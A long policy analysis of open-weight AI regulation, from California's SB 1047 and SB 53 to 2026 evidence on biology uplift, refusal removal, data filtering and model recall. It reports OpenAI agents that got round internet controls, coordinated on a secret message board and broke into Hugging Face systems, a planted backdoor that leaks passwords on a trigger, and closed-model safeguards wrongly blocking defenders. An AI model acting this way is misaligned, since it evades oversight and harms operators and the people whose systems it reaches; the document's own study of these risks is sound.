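A model by itself is harder to certify because fine-tuning changes it easily. Howard's example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of its original training time, its answers contradicted that position. When Howard wrote, the bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuned versions up to a limit of 25 per cent, more than 800 times as much. He inferred that nobody could show a model was safe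 before release, and that a duty to do so would end open release above the bill's threshold. He argued that this would "concentrate all AI power in the hands of big tech" and stop outsiders from studying large models to make them safer.

He also warned that Americans would come to depend on Chinese open models, the best of which he considered generally stronger than Meta's. The two warnings are hard to reconcile. If people could still download good Chinese models, big tech would not hold all the power, though the leading publishers of open models would no longer be American.

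Release is the developer's last chance to prevent a particular use of a model, although Howard is right that weights on a disk hurt nobody. A rule on deployment binds only people who obey it, and he conceded that this kind of regulation "can't actually control what people do". A criminal gang running a model in private would ignore a rule that a hospital using the same model would follow. Regulating deployment is suited to harms caused by identifiable organisations, such as the biased policing software Howard described, and to the possible dangers of misaligned models that a company runs but never publishes.

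Howard's proposal would also shift legal duties from the developers who release models to the organizations that deploy them. He wanted the law to cover any system whose models together exceeded the compute threshold. If Meta published a model above the threshold without deploying it, Meta would have no duties, but every hospital and start-up that built a product on the model would be running a covered system. Howard wanted to protect smaller developers, but he didn't discuss this effect.

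### Did the bill forbid open release?

Supporters denied that the bill threatened open-source AI. A commentary in The Nation (2024) answered "Malarkey" to the claim that legislators had almost designed the bill to end it. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li that, as he understood the latest text, the kill switch didn't apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Bengio said the drafters had limited the shutdown requirement in this way so that open-source developers could comply.

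Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, examined four disputed points: how certain developers had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, how far the kill switch extended, and which developers the bill covered. On the first point, Caltech researchers had called the required confidence "virtually impossible", although the bill's text at the time required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty.

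Brookings found it unclear whether Li had misrepresented the bill's kill switch requirement. When she wrote, the June text was still ambiguous about the covered model itself, as Andreessen Horowitz had also pointed out. Brookings gave the drafters too much credit when it said that earlier versions had unambiguously required developer control, because the February draft had covered copies held by "a person".

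Andreessen Horowitz's claims about who had to comply were weaker. The firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the developer's duties fell only on those who had trained such a model or fine-tuned one with a great deal of computing power. It also said that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1, already exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that limit applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model was known to exist.

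The supporters' reply was correct but didn't fully answer the objection. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury might think it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Bengio said that for open models much more advanced than existing ones, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". Both sides therefore expected the bill to deter some releases. Supporters thought it would deter the dangerous ones, while Howard thought it would deter all releases, because no developer could prove a model was safe.

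### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it didn't support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Anthropic (2024) named two dangers: large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks or bioweapons production, and AI systems that "act autonomously in destructive ways". Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred.

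Anthropic justified this liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. A developer is different, Anthropic argued, because it can in principle train a model to refuse. This reasoning is hard to apply to open weights, since users can train the refusals away. A company that publishes weights might say it is in the same position as the laptop maker. A court might answer that the company chose to put itself in that position, and that publishing the weights was itself careless. Anthropic, which sold access to closed models, didn't discuss open weights.

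Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's proposals in August. Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. This time Anthropic named only misuse, which it thought could become serious within one to three years. Amodei didn't explain why the company no longer mentioned destructive autonomous systems. He may have thought that misuse would persuade a governor more easily.

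### Who changed position after the amendments

An opponent who objects only to one clause should stop objecting once legislators remove it. In June, legislators added the $100 million threshold and narrowed the shutdown duty, and in August they narrowed that duty again.

The table compares some of the opponents' objections with what legislators did about them. It includes objections from a letter by members of Congress, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, and from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

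| Opponent or critic | Main objections | Relevant changes | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enforcement before any harm | Much narrower from August | Benefits likely outweigh costs |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Burden on start-ups, kill switch, liability | Cost threshold and partial limit on shutdown in June | Opposed on 2 August |
| Li | Kill switch, liability for misuse | The same June changes | Opposed on 6 August |
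| Members of Congress | The bill's "underlying construct" | Greater flexibility and clarity in August | Opposed on 19 August |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Premature, and duplicates federal work | None that met the objection | Opposed on 22 August |
| AI Alliance | Duties over models outside the developer's control | Shutdown duty limited, but not testing or release | Unclear |

Only Anthropic clearly changed its position after the August amendments, and the amendments it had requested weren't about open weights. Andreessen Horowitz called the cost threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million to train models. Some of its other objections, such as the claim that the bill violated the US Constitution, had nothing to do with the shutdown duty. Because the firm invests in start-ups, it was probably more concerned about the cost to them than about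 that duty. But its letter and Li's op-ed both predate the August amendments, so they don't show how the firm or Li would have responded to them.

The members of Congress acknowledged that those changes improved the bill but still objected to it. Fortune reported that Nancy Pelosi and her colleagues sided with Li, who had warned of harm to smaller developers. The kill switch therefore can't have been their only reason for objecting.

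The amendments left in place the duties that mattered most to open developers, so continued opposition isn't evidence of bad faith. The AI Alliance had asked legislators to limit all of developers' obligations to cases where they had control, but legislators did this only for shutdown, not for testing or release. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said after the amendments that compliance would still be a significant burden for open-source companies (Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*). Howard later added a note that the Assembly committee had attributed the problems he found to a mistaken definition and said the drafters had meant to regulate systems. The final text still restricted the release of models.

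There is too little evidence to apply the test to Meta, LeCun or the Caltech researchers. Ng still opposed the bill in mid-July, after the June changes, but he didn't explain why in his brief remark.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting (Newsom, 2024). He didn't mention open weights, the difficulty of withdrawing a released model, or models that escape human control.

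One of his two main objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The other was that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Newsom's objections imply different threat models. His objection that the bill ignored whether AI is used in high-risk settings is close to Howard's view, since the danger is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, using AI badly. His objection that the bill ignored small models makes most sense as a worry about misuse, because a criminal may need only a small model that is good at biology or hacking. Rules for high-risk settings would do little about that criminal, and small models are the easiest to download and run in private.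 If that objection is right, it is a reason to extend safety duties to small open models, which Newsom did not propose.

Newsom was clearer about what might change his mind. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to his own administration's studies of threats to critical infrastructure. Like NTIA, he placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. He was also protecting an industry, and noted near the start of his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected OpenAI's argument that states should leave national security risks to the federal government.

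GZERO Media reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believe in "oversight of massive corporations". So both sides claimed to be resisting big technology companies. Wiener wanted the public to be able to hold them to account, while opponents such as Howard wanted others to be able to compete with them.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that kept the main dangers from SB 1047. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The last item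 makes loss of control more explicit than it was in SB 1047.

SB 53 dropped the duties that had most worried open developers, which were the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they deploy them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so the law doesn't make Howard's distinction. That matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because a company can describe its tests before it publishes weights even if it can't prove that the model is safe.

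New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislators passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its use of "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It credited a working group that Newsom had assembled, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, when it wanted companies to publish safety plans and describe them honestly but decide the contents themselves. Anthropic had also wanted companies with poor plans to share liability for a catastrophe, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

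Under SB 53, a company that finds a serious danger in its model must disclose how it assessed the risk, but the state can't stop it from publishing the weights. Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to see this as a loss. In 2024, Brookings had judged that limiting the state's power to sue before a catastrophe made SB 1047 much less protective. Anthropic's explanation was about how much the state should prescribe to any developer, open or closed.

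## Later evidence on misuse, recall, scrutiny and concentration

NTIA and Governor Newsom both wanted better evidence before anyone imposed strict rules on AI developers. Some is now available. Researchers have observed novices attempting virology with and without AI, and OpenAI has lost control of agents running on models whose weights it had never published. Little of this evidence directly compares open and closed models, so most of it tests the assumptions behind the 2024 arguments rather than their conclusions.

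### Novices with and without AI

People who feared that open weights would arm amateurs assumed that AI helps amateurs with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instruction, working on tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy. About half the participants could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

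In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about work at a desk. Their novices attempted difficult biology problems with or without AI.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Eight sets of written and computer-based problems |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
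| Models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Mostly the same generation |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Answers 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

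They then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95 per cent range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's rate was 6.6 per cent, so the estimate implies a rate of 8.7 per cent with AI, with a range from about 4.5 to 15.5 per cent. AI may therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. But at nearly every intermediate step, more of the AI group got that far, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

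The two studies are compatible if AI mainly supplies knowledge and laboratory work also requires manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. AI is better suited to desk work. On three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results, novices with AI beat the experts, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more practised user might get more out of them than the novices in either study did.

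In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that a chatbot's bomb-making instructions add little to what a search engine finds. As a general claim about AI, this no longer holds for written problems. MIRI's opposing view, that a model can combine information and tailor it to the user, has held up better on those problems. One laboratory trial did not refute the Center's claim, but it was too small to settle the matter and used models that are now more than a year old.

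Neither study included a group with open weights. But the companies switched off their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, for the laboratory trial, so its participants had access close to what open weights of the same quality would have given them. Open models have since passed the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests, judging by the lag behind closed models that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, measured in 2026.

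How much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. In the desk study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If nine in ten attackers could do the same, publishing the weights would add only a tenth of the increase in risk over web search, by the same arithmetic as for the hospital break-ins. But the participants were answering set questions, which there is less reason for a model to refuse than a request for an attack plan, and developers may have tightened their safeguards since.

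### What developers say about uplift

Developers' statements about dangerous models tend to be precautionary. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 among its models, doesn't rule out that possibility either.

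In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The disclosure is evidence that some people try to misuse models this way, which the trials couldn't provide, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped them. Like OpenAI with the state-linked hackers in its comment to NTIA, Anthropic could act because it ran the model itself.

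Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Anthropic sells an alternative to these models. By definition, the developer can't watch people who run downloaded models, but it takes evidence to show whether those people can do more harm than they could with the alternatives.

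### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the larger version as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain a published model but couldn't build one of the same quality.

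They trained away almost all of the model's refusals without making it less capable. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They compared these versions with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for serious risk.

- **Biology.** The retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.
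- **Hacking.** Retraining hardly helped. Every version, and o3 too, failed all the simulated network break-ins unless the testers gave hints.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little risk in biology. Its study was close to the test for misuse that MIRI had proposed to NTIA. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. It also left out self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold. The study therefore tested the assumption about misuse but not the one about misalignment.

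Wallace and colleagues also warned that small risks can add up over a series of releases, as in the example of the five small steps, and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They said the comparison with existing models influenced this decision more than it had influenced OpenAI's earlier decisions.

Few other developers have done as much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none. This lack of testing is part of the reason supporters of openness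 can say that nobody has shown a model to be dangerous.

### Safeguards that might survive release

Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed soon after its release. Seger and her co-authors had expected this in 2023. Because people can remove a model's refusals, researchers have tried training models that never learn the dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about sensitive biology. Their filter searched for suspicious terms and, in one version, used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The strictest version discarded 8 to 10 per cent of the documents, but the resulting model did no worse on unrelated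 tests.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, as an attacker might. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, tend to fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is only about 1/1,800 of the text in their original training, and O'Brien and colleagues conceded that an attacker who can train a model at all can easily train it for longer. They expected good data to be harder to get than more training. The harmless collection of biology papers they used, together with its tests, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

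The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A person who can find the text that way could also read it without the model, so this weakness matters less. But none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with such text.

OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. It had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well at biology as a similar closed model without that reduction. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI reduced the data rather than removing it. Casper and colleagues considered it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

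Filtering also does little to prevent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model trained without virology data can still deceive its users. Filtering, the most promising safeguard for open weights, therefore supports the view that developers can reduce misuse without withholding their models, but it does not weaken the argument for withholding them because of misalignment.

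### Switching off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 pm but was unavailable by 9:59, so Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

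The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023, and Bengio in his op-ed on SB 1047, assumed that a company can withdraw a closed model when something goes wrong. The June suspension is good evidence that it can. It is unclear whether the suspension protected anyone, and the government published no detailed technical explanation. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, a blog post by the software company Appwrite, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do much the same.

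Anthropic was arguing from marginal risk, as defenders of open weights do. If it was right, a hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on the Friday evening could have switched to another model, just as the hackers OpenAI cut off could have switched to Mixtral.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of this to a research model that it used only internally. It said the models had operated under reduced safeguards and acted in ways that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to solve the problem the test had set,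 not to cause damage.

OpenAI held the weights and ran the computers, so it could recall the model at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

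A company that retains control of its models can guard against misuse by watching its customers and closing the accounts of those who do harm, as Anthropic did with the people interested in biological weapons. To guard against misalignment, it has to watch its own systems, including models that no customer has ever used. The final text of SB 1047 covered such unreleased models. Withholding a model from the public did not prevent the July break-in, because the model did its damage before anyone outside could use it.

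Once OpenAI understood what had happened, though, it had to deal only with its own computers, whereas a published model would also have been on other people's.

The incident doesn't show whether publishing weights makes such escapes more likely, because it involved no open model for comparison. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI maintained that the guardrails on its public services would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, the danger came from running a capable model without its usual protections. Anyone who downloads open weights can also run them without such protections. This fits MIRI's account of the careless host, though in this case the host was OpenAI.

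Tse and colleagues, who published their framework four months after the incident, hold that the evidence doesn't show open release making loss of control worse. The incident doesn't disprove this view, but it undermines the idea that a closed model is a safe baseline, so "no worse than closed" is a less reassuring standard than it seemed in 2024.

The incident also produced some evidence for openness. CBS News reported that Hugging Face's staff needed AI to help them investigate, but the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead. Kapoor and colleagues had argued in 2024 that open models can help defenders as well as attackers. This is only one case, but it shows that safeguards meant to stop criminals can also hinder a victim's investigation.

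Developers can also keep the power to recall a model temporarily by delaying the release of its weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 because of concerns about dual-use risks. It let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. In advice to NTIA, Google and OpenAI had recommended a similar approach. The example shows that a company whose strategy depends on open weights can still delay releasing them, but not that the delay catches the faults that matter.

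### Comparing outside tests with inside ones

The argument from scrutiny assumes that people who can look inside a model find faults that others miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested this assumption on audits for bias. An ordinary "black-box" audit changes the model's input, such as the sex of a job applicant, and checks whether the answer changes. The paper's "white-box" audit instead altered the model's internal activity along a direction that represents the concept being tested. It often indicated substantial bias in models that had shown little under the black-box audit.

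A different kind of black-box test confirmed that the bias was real. Someone who knew where to look could therefore have found it from outside, but only the internal test showed where to look. This is good evidence for Hugging Face's claim to NTIA that some tests need access to a model's internals.

It is weaker support for publication. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model without receiving its weights. Seger and her co-authors, and RAND in its comment to NTIA, had expected such controlled access to provide many of the benefits of publication. Their claim remains mostly untested because developers rarely offer it. Most outside evaluators still have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous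 Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out drawbacks of black-box access even for measuring what a model can do: a service's guardrails can hide the model's real abilities, and request limits can leave evaluators with too few results to draw firm conclusions.

### What published weights revealed

Some safety findings did depend on weights that people could download or train for themselves. Researchers found that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead of removing it, and that a little further training brings it back. Tse and colleagues rely on this work when they warn developers not to trust such safeguards. Nobody could have learned this by questioning a chatbot, since a model with hidden knowledge may give the same answers as one that never had it.

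Casper and colleagues credited the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and cited two examples. Two examples are too few to show widespread use, so they only slightly weaken the objection to Greenblatt's essay that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. *Deep Ignorance* did not need a large model, but it did need full control over the training data, which most companies that publish weights do not release.

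Published weights can also contain a fault hidden from everyone who downloads them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When the altered model encountered its trigger while working as a coding assistant, it disclosed the project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought almost none of the tools companies now run would detect such a change.

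The backdoor resembles the odd phrase in the invented release of 1 March, which seemed to be a fault that people would need the weights to find. But having the weights may not be enough. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature showing that the file they received is the one the developer published. That check would reveal a change made after publication, but not a fault already in the published file. The claim that open models are safer because many people can inspect them looks weaker for this kind of fault.

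### What outsiders learned by permission

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They published 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own technical report, and concentrated on the secret message board where the agents coordinated their attack. This account of misaligned behaviour in a leading model is far more detailed than anyone could get by using the model through a chat page.

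But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the earlier weeks of missed warning signs, when the company might have prevented the attack, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of those weeks. The main weakness of granted access is that the company that made the mistake decides what outsiders may examine.

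Publishing the weights wouldn't have solved this problem, because they don't contain the records the investigators needed of what the agents had written to one another. They also don't show what OpenAI's staff had seen and when, which a fuller inquiry would need to know. An outsider with a copy of the model could usefully have tried to reproduce the behaviour, but couldn't have reconstructed what happened in July. For incidents like this one, a rule that gives investigators access to a company's records would help more than a rule in favour of open weights.

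In another dispute, two days before Fable 5 was suspended, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" for covertly limiting what the model could do. Anthropic then withdrew the limits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Hugging Face had warned NTIA about changes of this kind. The dispute supports an argument for downloadable models that has little to do with looking inside them, because nobody can quietly change a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. But public complaints were enough to change this closed model, as they had been when GPT-4o flattered its users.

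### Four months behind

Whether open weights disperse power depends partly on how good open models are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests of ability, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests and private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true figure is nearer seven or eight months. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from other companies, some of which may run the models badly. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight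 models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

All these figures count against Withers's forecast of a widening gap, and they mean that OpenAI's plan leaves only months to build defences. A shorter lag strengthens the case for open weights among people who fear concentration, but makes the models more worrying to people who fear misuse.

The leading open models now come largely from Chinese companies, which has become a separate dispute. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 ranks first among open models on Epoch's measure of cyber skills, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also among the strongest. In 2024, Stability AI's figures showed that outside developers built mainly on models from Google and Meta. The suppliers have changed, but there are still few of them. This is consistent with NTIA's view that open weights would do little for competition in training the most advanced models.

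### Who uses open models

NTIA thought open weights would do more for companies that build products, and the evidence for this has improved. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, which is perhaps an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

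Some large customers seem to agree. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open models and said its coding costs fell by 90 per cent, Cybernews reported. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open ones. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, nearly 6 in 10 senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

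Two companies and a statement of intentions can't show what share of AI use has moved to open models. Download counts aren't much better. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b include people who tried it once and leave out companies that downloaded it last year and use it every day. GitHub had predicted that competition from open models would make closed ones cheaper. Revolut saved money by switching suppliers, which shows that it had an alternative, but confirming GitHub's prediction would require evidence that prices fell at Anthropic or OpenAI.

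The argument about concentration gained most from the suspension of Fable 5. During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they had built on if someone had the power to shut it down. They were worried about open models, but in June 2026 the users of a closed model lost access. A government, rather than a competitor, ordered the suspension, and it took effect before customers could make other arrangements. NTIA had written little about this kind of political power in its chapter on competition.

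A European business that had downloaded an open model before such an order could have kept using it. How independent that makes the business depends on who owns the computers that run the model. The largest open models need more hardware than most businesses have, so many will rent it, and a government can pressure the companies that rent it out. A business that rents would still have the weights and could take them to another supplier.

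## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Caleb Withers warned NTIA that Chinese laboratories were learning from American open weights. By the summer of 2026 the strongest open models came from China, and officials in Washington were considering whether to stop American companies from using them. People still worried about criminal use and irreversible releases, but much of the argument was now about copying, competition and dependence on a rival.

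### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding, and its licence allowed commercial use. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, because investors feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for its chips.

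The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that if America restricted open models, China would fill the gap. DeepSeek caught up while American companies were still free to publish their weights. DeepSeek's R1 is therefore good evidence that restricting American weights alone wouldn't keep capable models out of circulation, but not that restrictions would have helped China.

OpenAI soon said it had signs that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Many experts thought so too, according to ASIS International. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The complaint was that DeepSeek had distilled a competitor's model without permission.

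The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for America to have leading open models "founded on American values", because open models might become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". It also said that open models free start-ups from dependence on a closed provider and that academic researchers need access to weights. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

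The danger in this part of the plan is that the world will come to rely on foreign models, and the remedy is to help Americans publish more of their own. Elsewhere the administration called for testing leading models for weapons and cyber risks and for research on keeping AI under control, but it made neither a condition of publishing weights. It also didn't repeat NTIA's proposal to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later.

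### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it had tested. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, blamed American policy for the competition, citing bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of model releases. He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). DW reported that President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

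On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable while developing K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and had trained its models on advanced Nvidia servers, either newly acquired or reached through Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted that he didn't explain how the government knew about the distillation. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

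Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot released K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5 only in the last stages of K3's training.

Older Claude models could have contributed more. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of putting 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One (2026)). It later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks. That averages about 27 exchanges a day per account, fewer than many programmers make, so individual accounts may not have looked suspicious.

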